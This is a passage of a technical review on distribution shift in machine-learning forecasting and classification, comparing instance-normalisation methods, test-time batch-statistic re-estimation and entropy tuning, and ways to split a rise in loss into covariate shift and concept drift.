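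Cycles can also arrive early or late. If a town's evening peak moves from six o'clock to seven, the mean, the standard deviation and the strength of the daily cycle all stay the same. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeAPN*, predict this phase shift along with the future mean, and use the predicted shift to correct the forecast during denormalisation. They report lower errors than earlier reversible methods on seven datasets with four backbones.

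Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Distribution Shift in Time Series Forecasting with Instance Normalization Flows*, avoid choosing statistics in advance. Their method, IN-Flow, learns an invertible transformation g and forecasts with

ŷ = g⁻¹(f(g(x)))

The transformation stacks instance normalisation with coupling layers. A coupling layer splits the variables into two groups, h₁ and h₂. It leaves h₁ unchanged and replaces h₂ with h₂ · s(h₁) + t(h₁), where s and t are learned functions. Because h₁ is still available, the step is easy to undo for any t and any nonzero s. If s(h₁) = 0.5 and t(h₁) = 1, a value of 6 in h₂ becomes 4, and (4 − 1)/0.5 gives 6 again.

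IN-Flow also alternates between two training steps, updating the backbone to reduce error on the first 90% of the training data and updating the transformation to reduce error on the remaining 10%. This favours transformations that still work on data the backbone has not fitted. With N-BEATS as the backbone, IN-Flow's MSE was 2% to 31% lower than RevIN's in all 24 settings. IN-Flow also beat the Non-stationary Transformer and its variants on three datasets, by 2% to 53%.

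Berthelier and colleagues are more sceptical of IN-Flow. In their view, it essentially goes back to the standard statistics and adds an affine layer fitted to validation data. If so, the gain may come more from how it is trained than from the flexible transformation.

NoRIN attacks a different limit. Moving and stretching a window cannot change the shape of its distribution, so an extreme value remains as extreme as before relative to the rest. NoRIN bends the scale as well:

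z = ε + δ · arcsinh((x − median)/MAD)

x = median + MAD · sinh((z − ε)/δ)

These δ and ε are new quantities, unrelated to the δ of cmIN. The function arcsinh is close to a straight line near zero and grows like a logarithm far from it, and sinh is its inverse. The window 8, 10, 12, 14, 116, whose last reading is faulty, has a median of 12 and a MAD of 2. The scaled values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 52, and arcsinh turns them into −1.44, −0.88, 0, 0.88 and 4.64. This keeps the upward trend and brings the faulty reading much closer to the others.

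The inverse step magnifies errors far from the median. With δ = 1 and ε = 0, a backbone output that is 0.5 too high raises the forecast by about 1 unit near the median, but by 67 units at the level of the faulty reading.

*NoRIN* reports that when δ and ε were trained jointly with the backbone, they drifted within a few epochs to values at which the method behaved like RevIN. The paper calls this the degeneration problem and explains that the loss barely depends on δ and ε, because the backbone can adjust its weights to compensate. The method therefore chooses them before the final training, first from the quantiles of the training data and then by a search that trains the model dozens of times and compares validation errors. NoRIN then had a lower MSE than RevIN in 83 of the 90 settings, by 0.056 on average.

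In the paper's formula, the median and the MAD come from the window, so δ and ε only multiply the arcsinh values and add a constant, just as γ and β do in RevIN. They can be absorbed into the backbone in the same way, by replacing f with g(u) = (f(δu + ε) − ε)/δ. The curve bends by the same amount for every δ, so a large δ does not straighten it into RevIN, contrary to the paper's claim. For that to happen, the divisor inside the arcsinh would have to grow with δ. With a linear backbone such as DLinear, δ and ε do not change the set of possible forecasters.

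The values of δ and ε can still affect how well training goes. On one ETT dataset with Informer, the MSE was 0.490 with δ = 1 and ε = 0, and 0.430 with the best values found. The search may therefore have tuned the optimisation more than the shape. The paper describes no comparable search for the rival methods, which makes the 83 wins less impressive.

The range of data is also narrow. Four of the five datasets are ETT series, which come from two electrical transformers, each recorded at two sampling rates, so the 90 settings are far from 90 independent tests. The five datasets do not include Electricity, where RevIN's apparent failure on outliers helped motivate the method.

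### Statistics that change within the window

SAN gives each slice its own statistics, and Jibao and colleagues go down to single time steps. They call this inner-instance normalisation and propose two versions. The simpler one, LD, normalises the window as usual and then subtracts a learned number aₜ at each position t. On the way out it adds a learned number pₙ at each step n of the horizon:

x̃ₜ = (xₜ − μₓ)/σₓ − aₜ

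ŷₙ = σₓ · (f(x̃)ₙ + pₙ) + μₓ

An earlier form also learned a scale for each position, but it overfitted.

These numbers are the same for every window, but a window can start at any hour, so position 1 is three in the morning in one window and noon in another. Daily cycles therefore cancel out across windows, leaving mostly the average drift from the start of a window to its end. A linear backbone with constant terms can absorb both aₜ and pₙ anyway.

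On Electricity at 720 steps, LD scored almost the same as RevIN with N-BEATS (0.225 against 0.224) and SCINet (0.199 against 0.198). With Informer, LD scored 0.243 against RevIN's 0.621, so it fixed the failure that RevIN caused for that backbone.

The second version, LCD, predicts its corrections from the window:

ŷₙ = sₙ(x − μₓ) · f(x̃)ₙ + h(x)

Here h(x) is a predicted mean for the horizon and sₙ is a separate scale for each future step. On six datasets at 96 steps, LCD reduced the MSE of DLinear, PatchTST and iTransformer by 6% to 9% on average. With two older transformers as backbones, its error was about 10% lower than SAN's.

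Part of that gain may come from added capacity. By Jibao and colleagues' parameter counts, the linear form of LCD would add 2.2 million parameters for the 321 clients of Electricity, with a window of 72 and a horizon of 96, while RevIN adds 642. LCD is therefore comparable in size to a complete linear forecaster. It also multiplies the backbone's output by a second function of the window, which a linear model such as DLinear cannot do on its own.

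Li, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *APT*, use the clock instead of the position. APT takes the time of day and the day of the week at the start of the window and at the end of the horizon, and converts them into learned vectors. It compares these with a small library of typical vectors, or prototypes, and blends the closest ones, so that rare combinations of hour and day borrow from common ones. Two small networks turn the result into a scale γₜ and an offset βₜ, which take the place of RevIN's fixed γ and β:

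ŷ = σ · (f(γₜ(x − μ)/σ + βₜ) − βₜ)/γₜ + μ

The statistics μ and σ can come from RevIN, Dish-TS or SAN. The module has only 1,500 to 5,000 parameters. The networks that generate γₜ and βₜ first train alone for a few epochs, with the backbone frozen.

Unlike the other methods, APT adds information from outside the window's values. A Friday and a Saturday can begin with the same morning load and continue differently. A nonlinear backbone can learn to respond to their different γₜ and βₜ. With a linear backbone, the timestamp can only change the constant term, because γₜ cancels out of the coefficients on the window's values.

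Li and colleagues report gains of 4% to 40% on the two hourly ETT datasets and on exchange rates, and little change on steadier data. The exchange-rate gain is odd because the series is daily, so APT can use only the day of the week, which one would expect to help little in predicting a currency's level months ahead. With iTransformer as the backbone, adding APT to RevIN cut the MSE from 0.468 to 0.416. Something other than calendar information, perhaps the extra stage of training, may be responsible.

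### Comparisons by other researchers

Most of these methods come out clearly ahead in the paper that introduced them. The tables in *APT* are useful because the method is an add-on, so its creators have little stake in how the normalisers underneath it rank. The figures below are the normalisers' MSEs without APT, for a window of 336 values, averaged over four horizons from 96 to 720. CATS is a transformer, and SparseTSF is a very small linear model.

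| Backbone | Dataset | No normaliser | RevIN | Dish-TS | SAN | FAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | Electricity | 0.168 | 0.165 | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| CATS | ETTh1 | 0.486 | 0.448 | 0.485 | 0.472 | 0.482 |
| CATS | ETTh2 | 0.533 | 0.392 | 0.466 | 0.406 | 0.487 |
| CATS | Exchange | 0.888 | 0.401 | 0.774 | 0.521 | 0.458 |
| CATS | Traffic | 0.554 | 0.421 | 0.438 | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| CATS | Weather | 0.229 | 0.221 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.231 |
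| SparseTSF | Electricity | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.172 | 0.166 |
| SparseTSF | ETTh1 | 0.436 | 0.427 | 0.477 | 0.564 | 0.497 |
| SparseTSF | ETTh2 | 0.515 | 0.399 | 0.933 | 0.619 | 0.467 |
| SparseTSF | Exchange | 0.352 | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.350 | 0.443 |
| SparseTSF | Traffic | 0.443 | 0.445 | 0.461 | 0.651 | 0.432 |
| SparseTSF | Weather | 0.254 | 0.252 | 0.240 | 0.226 | 0.228 |

With CATS, RevIN had the lowest error on all six datasets. With SparseTSF, the best method varied by dataset, and FAN did best on Electricity and Traffic, which have strong daily and weekly cycles. Dish-TS beat RevIN in only one of the twelve comparisons.

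*NoRIN* reports even worse results for Dish-TS. With Informer, which had gained so much on electricity data in the original paper, Dish-TS did worse than no normalisation in 12 of 15 settings. Its results also varied greatly between random seeds. On exchange rates at 96 steps with PatchTST, its MSE was 0.93 with a standard deviation of 1.05, against a steady 0.098 for RevIN. The loss of the location-scale property may be one cause, since exchange rates move to levels absent from the training data. *NoRIN* suggests badly behaved scale estimates and its own limited training budget as possible causes.

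A practitioner who already uses RevIN has no strong reason to expect an improvement from Dish-TS or SAN. The case for FAN is somewhat better where cycles dominate. The newest methods, such as LCD, NoRIN and TimeAPN, still need an independent comparison.

### A better forecaster on the same fixed rule

Even a reliable gain on these benchmarks would be weak evidence that a method handles drift. Electricity, Traffic, Weather, Exchange and the ETT series are standard datasets split by date, and nobody knows how much P(x) and the mapping changed between the training and test periods. A method may have a lower test error because it handles new input levels better, because it adapts to a change in the mapping that can be detected from the input window, or because it better fits a mapping that never changed.

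The last explanation is especially plausible for methods that predict the horizon's statistics. Fan, Wang and colleagues count the difference between window and horizon as a distribution shift, which they name inter-space shift. In the series that rises by 1 at each step, this difference is the same every year (δ = 2.68). It is part of the mapping from window to horizon, so a method that captures it forecasts better even without covariate shift or concept drift.

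Synthetic data could separate changes in the inputs from changes in the mapping, but the existing tests do not. Fan, Zheng and colleagues built series from segments of cosine waves, each with its own strength, period, phase and level. On one of these datasets, RevIN and the Non-stationary Transformer made forecasts 10% to 16% worse, and IN-Flow improved them. But they describe both the inputs and the mapping as continually changing in this data, so we cannot tell from the result which change IN-Flow repaired. The synthetic data for cmIN have a fixed mapping within each group of users. A cleaner experiment would shift only the levels in one test set and change only the horizons that follow familiar windows in another.

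Dish-TS, SAN and LCD learn how the horizon's level and scale depend on the window. In a frozen model, this part of the mapping stays the same on the second test set. Suppose that in training, the series was climbing, and slices with means of 12 and 22 were always followed by one with a mean of 32. Later, the same two slices are followed by one with a mean of 22. SAN's network receives the same window as before and predicts a mean of 32, so every predicted value is 10 too high and the squared error is 100. RevIN would make the same error because its backbone would have learned the same climb. If the two periods are equally common, the lower bound on a frozen model's mean squared error for this window is 25, however the mapping is divided between backbone and normaliser.

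APT adds timestamps to the input, so it can help with changes that follow the clock, such as the difference between working days and weekends. The timestamps do not distinguish one year from another. A reading of 50 megawatts on a Tuesday morning has the same timestamp before and after solar panels are installed, so a frozen model with APT gives the same afternoon forecast in both cases.

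## Does re-estimating batch statistics in classifiers get round the limit?

RevIN and its successors normalise each window separately. Re-estimating batch statistics, which is possible in many image classifiers, also uses other inputs that arrive at about the same time. The same input can then get different predictions in different months, so the bound for a fixed function no longer applies. But re-estimation uses no labels, so it can only respond to changes that are detectable in the inputs, and different causes can produce similar changes in the inputs.

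### Stored statistics and how to replace them

Batch normalisation is a type of layer inside a neural network. An image classifier turns each picture into many numerical features, such as the strength of vertical edges, and the layer standardises each feature. During training, it uses the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. It also keeps running averages of both, and these stored values, m and s, take over after deployment. A feature value u becomes

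g · (u − m)/s + b

where g and b are a learned scale and offset. The stored values are a form of global standardisation inside the network, and they have the same weakness. If fog changes the typical value of a feature, m and s no longer describe it.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recompute the statistics on unlabelled deployment images. Because a few images give a noisy estimate, they blend the new mean m′ with the stored one:

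blended mean = (N·m + n·m′)/(N + n)

Here n is the number of new images and N sets the weight given to the training statistics. The variances are blended in the same way. With N = 0 the layer uses only the new statistics, and with a very large N it effectively keeps the training statistics.

In the case N = 0, a little algebra shows what the change amounts to:

g · (u − m′)/s′ + b = (g·s/s′) · (u − m)/s + b + g·(m − m′)/s′

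Recomputing a feature's mean and standard deviation, from m and s to m′ and s′, has the same effect as keeping the stored statistics and changing the learned scale g to g·s/s′ and the learned shift b to b + g·(m − m′)/s′. Suppose m = 2, s = 1, g = 1 and b = 0, and the new statistics are m′ = 5 and s′ = 2. With the recomputed statistics, a value of 7 becomes (7 − 5)/2 = 1. With the stored statistics, it standardises to (7 − 2)/1 = 5, and the adjusted scale of 0.5 and shift of −1.5 give 0.5 × 5 − 1.5 = 1. Re-estimation therefore adjusts two numbers per feature, and the inputs alone determine the adjustment.

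Re-estimating batch statistics fully corrects the shift if every image undergoes the same change of contrast and brightness. The first layer of a typical image classifier computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. Multiplying every pixel by a positive constant and adding a second constant multiplies each sum by the first constant and adds a fixed amount to it. Normalising with the new mean and standard deviation removes both changes, so the rest of the network receives the same input as before.

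Re-estimation can also repair a changed mapping. In the chemical process, for example, the new sensor reads 10% too high. If readings used to have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, they now have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 5.5. With the new statistics, a reading of 55 standardises to 0, as 50 did before. This works for the same reason that centring worked after the jump in the level c, but only if the mix of products is the same as before.

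### Tuning the scale and offset for confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go a step further. Their method, short for "test entropy", also recomputes the statistics on each batch, but then tunes g and b to make the classifier more confident. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ p_c · ln p_c, summed over the classes c

For each batch, Tent takes one gradient step on the scale g and shift b to lower the average entropy of the model's predictions. A prediction of 60% against 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and a more confident one of 90% against 10% has 0.33. The updated g and b, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, apply from the next batch onwards.

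The case for entropy is empirical. Wang and colleagues found that on corrupted images, confident predictions are more often correct, and stronger corruption makes predictions less confident. Neither finding guarantees that making a prediction more confident makes it more accurate.

### Gains on corrupted images

Both methods became known for their results on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to 50,000 photographs at five severities. In tests by Schneider and colleagues, re-estimation raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 39.2% to 50.7%, and it helped all 25 architectures they tried. When re-estimation ignored the training statistics entirely, it needed about eight images to beat the frozen model, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. Tent lowered the error rate to 44.0%, from 49.9% with re-estimation alone.

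The 2020 papers also reported cases where these methods did not help. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, re-estimation barely changed the error (61.1% against 60.9%), because one mean cannot fit both fog and noise. It also did not improve networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, probably because those images were already varied enough. Tent did not help on two test sets of newly collected ordinary photographs. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

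Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10-C, a similar benchmark with small images in ten classes. They used one network and 10,000 images for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent:

| Severity | Frozen model | Re-estimated statistics | Tent |
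|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 88.33 | 89.12 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 83.38 | 84.79 |
| 5 (most severe) | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 |

Re-estimation was worse than the frozen model in 7 of the 75 conditions, and Tent was worse in 6. These were mostly mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. At the mildest brightness change, re-estimation lost 0.79 points and Tent 1.14.

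Re-estimation gives large gains under severe corruption, and six years of further work have not overturned this result. But these benchmarks test only covariate shift, because a foggy photograph of a dog still shows a dog. They also present the classes in equal numbers and in random order, which matters a lot for re-estimation.

### When the mix of classes changes

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature. Negative cases have values around −1 and positive cases around +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model predicts "positive" above 0. With equal numbers of each, the feature's overall mean is 0. A positive case is misclassified if it falls more than two standard deviations below its class mean, which happens about 2% of the time.

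Now 90% of cases are positive, but the feature's distribution within each class is unchanged, which is label shift. The mean of the feature rises to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and re-estimation subtracts it. Positive cases are now centred at 0.2, only 0.4 standard deviations above the threshold, so about 34% of them fall on the wrong side. Negative cases are centred at −1.8 and are almost never misclassified, but they make up only 10% of cases. The overall error rises from about 2% to about 31%. Dividing by the new standard deviation does not help, because it cannot change the sign of a value.

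Leaving the model alone would have kept the error at 2%. The best response is to lower the threshold to −ln(9)/8, or about −0.27, so that the model predicts "positive" slightly more often. This reduces the error to about 1.2%. Re-estimation in effect raises the threshold to 0.8, a shift in the wrong direction and about three times as large as the best adjustment.

A sensor reading 0.8 too high would have raised the mean by the same amount as the label shift, and subtracting 0.8 would then have been right. The mean alone is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart. The full distributions differ in this example, because the faulty sensor leaves two equal peaks and the label shift leaves one large and one small, but standard re-estimation does not use that information.

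Blending the training mean with the new mean limits the damage. If the two count equally (N = n), the layer subtracts 0.4 and the classifier misclassifies about 12% of positive cases. But the same blend would remove only half of a real sensor error.

A batch can be unbalanced even when the overall class proportions are stable. If a whole batch is positive, re-estimation centres it on the threshold, so the model misclassifies half of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, measured the effect on a model trained on photographs and tested on other styles of picture. Their adapted version re-estimated the batch statistics and averaged the predictions for each image and its mirror image. It worked well when the classes arrived mixed, but when the images arrived grouped by class, its accuracy was 22.58%, against 50.88% for the unchanged model. Using a few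 labels per batch to choose between the available versions brought accuracy back to 51.28%, roughly the same as leaving the model unchanged.

Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, found the same problem in a more natural setting. Paul trained three networks on one collection of leaf photographs and tested them on another, for six pairs of collections. Re-estimation lowered the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.119 for ResNet50 and 0.060 for a second network. It raised the third network's score by 0.013, so the phrase "uniformly harms" in the abstract is too strong. The harm tended to be greater where the proportions of the diseases differed more (a rank correlation of 0.62). The size of this correlation is uncertain because the 18 results come from only six pairs, but its direction is what we would expect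 from the example.

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) list unbalanced classes, small batches and mixed corruptions as the three conditions that distort re-estimated statistics. They recommend networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute the statistics within each image, so the mix of classes in the batch doesn't affect them. This removes one cause of failure, but confidence tuning can still fail for another reason.

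### Why confidence tuning reinforces a wrong mapping

With two classes, let z be the classifier's score and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) its probability for the positive class. The slope of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

Lowering the entropy therefore pushes a positive score up and a negative score down. The formula does not include the true label. *ZeroSiam* (2025) makes the same point for many classes, where the method raises the highest score whether or not it belongs to the right class.

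Suppose a classifier gives the window 10, 12, 14, 12 a score of 1, which means a 73% probability that the next value will be in one class. If the mapping has reversed, the prediction is wrong. Tuning might raise the score to 3 and the probability to 95%. Anyone who monitors confidence would take this for an improvement, but the classifier makes the same mistake, and its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class, rises from 1.31 to 3.05.

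Tuning can change predictions only because all images share g and b. Suppose three images have scores 1, 1 and −1. Each of the first two pushes the offset b up as much as the third pushes it down, so b rises. Once b has risen by 1, the third image crosses the threshold, and all three then push b up. This corrects a mistake if the third image belongs in the same class as the other two, and introduces one if it doesn't.

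This explains why Tent often works. It tends to move the threshold out of regions with many images and into the sparse region between classes. In the label-shift example, it would undo some of the damage, because after re-estimation the threshold cuts through the large group of positive cases, with about two thirds of them on the correct side. Tent cannot detect that two groups have swapped labels, because the groups look the same as before.

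Tuning makes matters worse when most predictions in a region are already wrong. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to others. At one of these, the model called 62.8% of images normal when the true figure was 49.8%, and tuning reduced this to 52.4%. At another, it called 85.0% normal when the true figure was 49.6%, and after tuning it called every image normal. The labels had not changed at either hospital. At the second, the shift had moved more than half of the tumour images to the normal side of the threshold, and tuning then treated them as normal.

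Niu and colleagues describe the same collapse on ImageNet-C under severe but not moderate noise. *CAMA* (2026) proves a related result for models that match images with text. Once the model ranks the same class first for every image in a batch, driving the entropy to zero forces that class's average probability to 1. Distorted batch statistics cannot explain the collapses on the tissue images and on ImageNet-C, because the networks in both cases used group normalisation.

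Nielen and colleagues make collapse less likely by weighting each image in inverse proportion to how often the model predicts its class. On ImageNet-C with images ordered by class, this raised a ResNet's accuracy from 31.4% to 46.8%, while Tent lowered it to 30.3%. With a transformer, accuracy was 56.2% with one value of a smoothing setting and 42.2% with another, compared with 53.0% for Tent. This method, too, uses only the model's own predictions.

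### From synthetic regime shifts to financial markets

Time series are a harder test, because both the inputs and the mapping may change. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared leaving a small convolutional network frozen, re-estimating its batch statistics, and tuning only g and b. They justify the third option by the algebraic identity above, since changes in g and b can cancel a shift in a feature's mean and spread.

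For predictions of direction (up or down), the tuning lowers the entropy of the predictions and penalises differences between those for a window and for a slightly altered copy. Numerical forecasts have no entropy to lower, so the tuning instead reduces their spread across several altered copies. Each update uses the 64 most recent windows and five gradient steps, with a penalty on large changes. If the model's uncertainty exceeds the 80th percentile of its validation values, the method skips the tuning and only refreshes the statistics.

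The first stage used ETTh1, one of the electrical-transformer datasets, with 96 hours of input and a 96-hour horizon. Wu and colleagues added three artificial shifts:

- a gradual drift, which slowly multiplies the series and adds to it;
- bursts of noise, with 1.5 or 2 times the usual standard deviation;
- structural switches, which redraw the strength and timing of the cycles two or three times without changing the mean.

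They conclude that tuning g and b works best under gradual drift, helps partly with noise bursts and does not solve structural switches. This is plausible, because the gradual drift is almost a location-scale change within any one window. The results table gives weaker support, because it reports a different method for each shift and so compares no two methods on the same shift. The mean absolute error was 0.22 for the frozen model under gradual drift, 0.29 for tuning under noise and 1.26 for re-estimation under structural switches. The evidence for tuning under gradual drift is a plot in which its errors are lower than the frozen model's late in the series. Under structural switches, the R² was −20.8, which means a squared error almost 22 times that of a simple baseline.

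The second stage predicted whether the next day's price would rise or fall for two American share-index funds, SPY and QQQ, and for the euro against the dollar. Training ran from 2000 to 2016 and testing from 2020 to 2025, a period that covers the pandemic, high inflation and the recovery. The table shows the share of days on which the predicted direction was right:

| Method | SPY | QQQ | EUR/USD |
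|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.516 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 0.498 | 0.525 | 0.520 |
| Tuned g and b | 0.512 | 0.463 | 0.516 |

With roughly 1,500 trading days, each figure has a standard error of about 0.013. Most of the differences are smaller than that or not much larger, and the clearest is the loss from tuning on QQQ. According to the text, re-estimation raised accuracy on SPY, but the table shows a slight fall.

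Wu and colleagues also tested the daily forecast losses. Re-estimation had a significantly lower loss than the frozen model on SPY and QQQ, and tuning had a much higher loss. For the euro, re-estimation was better according to the note beside the test, but the statistic is positive, which means re-estimation was worse under the paper's convention.

On SPY, tuning had the best accuracy and the worst loss. Overconfidence would explain this, because lowering the entropy pushes forecasts away from 50% even when 50% is the right answer. If a price is equally likely to rise or fall, a forecast of 50% has an average log loss of 0.69, and a forecast of 70% in either direction has 0.78.

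Wu and colleagues recommend re-estimation as the default for financial series, and tuning only where validation supports it. The evidence for re-estimation as the default is small gains in two closely related American funds, while the advice on tuning is better supported. The results do not show whether the mapping from inputs to outcomes changed between 2020 and 2025, because none of the three options uses the outcomes. Outcomes in this task are known a day later, so an update that uses labels could have tested for such a change and responded to it.

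## How can one tell which kind of drift a deployed model is suffering?

One can tell covariate shift from concept drift by examining a model's inputs together with the actual outcomes, but not from either alone. For most deployed models, the outcomes become known sooner or later. Someone who runs a share-price forecaster, for example, finds out within a day whether each forecast was right.

### Monitoring inputs and monitoring errors

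Input monitoring compares recent inputs with the training inputs. One can test each feature separately, or train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If that classifier does no better than chance, it has detected no difference between the two sets. Input monitoring needs no outcomes, so it works from the first day, but it detects only changes in P(x).

A drift alarm can go off even when the model is as accurate as before. The model may give little weight to the variable that shifted, or the performance measure may not respond to the shift (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*). In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) simulated an example with four features. The means of the first and fourth both fell from 1 to 0, but the fourth had no influence on the outcome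 and the model did not use it. Three existing tests flagged both features, although only the first contributed to the 5.4-point loss of accuracy.

Input-based monitors can also miss a change in the mapping from inputs to outcomes. In Solozobov's experiment with Lending Club loans, none of the input-based monitors reacted when only the outcomes changed.

Error monitoring compares predictions with outcomes and tracks the average loss. It measures harm directly, but a rise in loss can have several causes. Hard cases may have become more frequent, the mapping from inputs to outcomes may have changed, or the series may have grown, as when a town's load doubles and the MSE quadruples. Dividing each forecast error by the standard deviation of its look-back window removes the effect of growth, but separating the other two causes requires further analysis.

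### Splitting a rise in loss

Let p(x) and q(x) be the old and new frequencies of each input, and let e₀(x) and e₁(x) be the model's average loss at x under the old and new mappings. The rise in average loss then splits exactly into two parts:

Σ q(x)·e₁(x) − Σ p(x)·e₀(x) = Σ (q(x) − p(x))·e₀(x) + Σ q(x)·(e₁(x) − e₀(x))

The first part is the effect of covariate shift, with the old losses held fixed. The second is the effect of concept drift, measured on the new inputs. Suppose a model serves two groups of cases:

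| Group | Old share | New share | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The average loss rose from 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12 to 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.28. With the new shares and the old losses, it would have been 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.16. Covariate shift therefore accounts for 0.04 of the rise and concept drift for 0.12.

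The intermediate figure of 0.16 is the loss to expect if only the mix of cases has changed. It is useful because computing it requires no new outcomes. If the observed loss later settles near 0.16, the mapping has not changed in a way that hurts the model on average, whereas a loss of 0.28 shows that it has.

The split depends on the order of the steps, however. If we change the losses first and the shares second, the intermediate figure is again 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16, but concept drift now gets 0.04 and covariate shift gets 0.12. The split changes because half of the rise, 0.08, occurs only because group B became both larger and harder. Changing the shares first assigns this joint effect to concept drift. That suits a deployed model, since its operator usually cannot bring back the old mix of cases and wants to know how much the changed mapping adds to the loss on the present mix.

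The groups must also be fine enough to capture changes in the mix of cases. Suppose group B contains easy cases with a loss of 0 and hard ones with a loss of 0.5. If the share of hard cases in B rises from 40% to 80%, B's loss rises from 0.20 to 0.40, even though the loss on each kind of case is unchanged. With a split by group alone, 0.12 of the rise in overall loss counts as concept drift. If the split also separates easy cases from hard ones, the whole rise counts as covariate shift. The diagnosis depends on what counts as the input, as it did with the town's solar capacity.

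The second part measures a change in this model's loss, which is not quite the same as a change in the mapping. The mapping can change in a way that happens to lower the model's loss, or it can raise the loss on some inputs and lower it on others so that the net change is near zero. The loss can also rise because the outcomes have become noisier, in which case no new model would bring it back down.

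### Comparing old and new data where they overlap

The formula uses e₀(x) at every new input. For the growing town, whose mornings went from 40–60 megawatts to 60–80, there is no old loss at 70 megawatts, so the formula breaks down. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the two mappings only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. They define a shared input distribution

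s(x) ∝ p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is large where both p and q are large and zero where either is zero. The rise in loss then has three terms:

1. Σ (s(x) − p(x))·e₀(x), the effect of moving from the old inputs to the shared ones. It is large when hard but familiar cases have become more common.
2. Σ s(x)·(e₁(x) − e₀(x)), the effect of the changed mapping on the shared inputs.
3. Σ (q(x) − s(x))·e₁(x), the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the new ones. It is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

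For groups A and B, the shared distribution is 64% A and 36% B. The average loss on it is 0.136 with the old losses and 0.208 with the new ones, so the three terms are 0.016, 0.072 and 0.072. This method attributes only 0.072 of the rise to concept drift, where the two-part split gave 0.12:

| Split | Covariate shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|
| Concept drift measured on the new inputs | 0.040 | 0.120 |
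| Concept drift measured on the old inputs | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| Concept drift measured on the shared inputs | 0.088 | 0.072 |

The three splits agree when only one kind of drift has occurred. When both have, the percentages depend partly on convention, so a 60/40 result may not mean much.

With many features, nobody can list the frequency of every input, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the two samples are equally large, each old example gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of being new, and each new example a weight equal to its probability of being old. An old A case gets 0.4/1.2, or 0.33, and an old B case 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Examples that obviously belong to one period get almost no weight. The method still needs enough outcomes from the new period to evaluate a model, but not enough to train one.

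Their main example is a model that predicts whether a person has a job from 2018 US census data. They trained it on West Virginia, left out education on purpose, and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The method attributed 6.29 points of the drop to the changed mapping and 0.78 and 1.35 to the two covariate terms. An analyst who did not know about the omission might guess from this result that a variable was missing. Refitting the model on West Virginia with education included raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

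The table adds four more cases from the same paper. Each figure is the accuracy lost through that term, in points, with a standard error below one point.

| Case | Familiar but harder inputs | Changed mapping | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Trained only on people aged up to 25, used on all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
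| Trained mostly on people aged up to 25, used on all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, training that aligns the features | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

In the two age cases, the mapping term is close to zero, as it should be, because only the population covered by the training data changed. The method is less reliable at separating the two covariate terms. In the third row, most of the loss falls under rare or unseen inputs, which would suggest collecting new data, yet reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues say the division between these two terms may not mean much.

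The satellite rows measure shift in the features that a neural network computes from each image, not in the images themselves. The training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later. Ordinary training lost 7.4 points, almost all through covariate shift. The alternative method, which trained the network to make old and new features indistinguishable, lost 7.0 points, mostly because the mapping from features to labels changed. Aligning the features replaced covariate shift with concept drift, much as instance normalisation does in the example of the full car park. For a forecaster with RevIN, the same calculation can therefore give different diagnoses on raw and normalised windows, and both can be correct.

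The method is also limited to comparing two periods at a time, and it works for average losses but not for scores such as F1. It fails if the old and new inputs do not overlap at all. Its standard errors assume independent examples, but a forecaster's successive look-back windows share most of their values, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

### Which cases got worse

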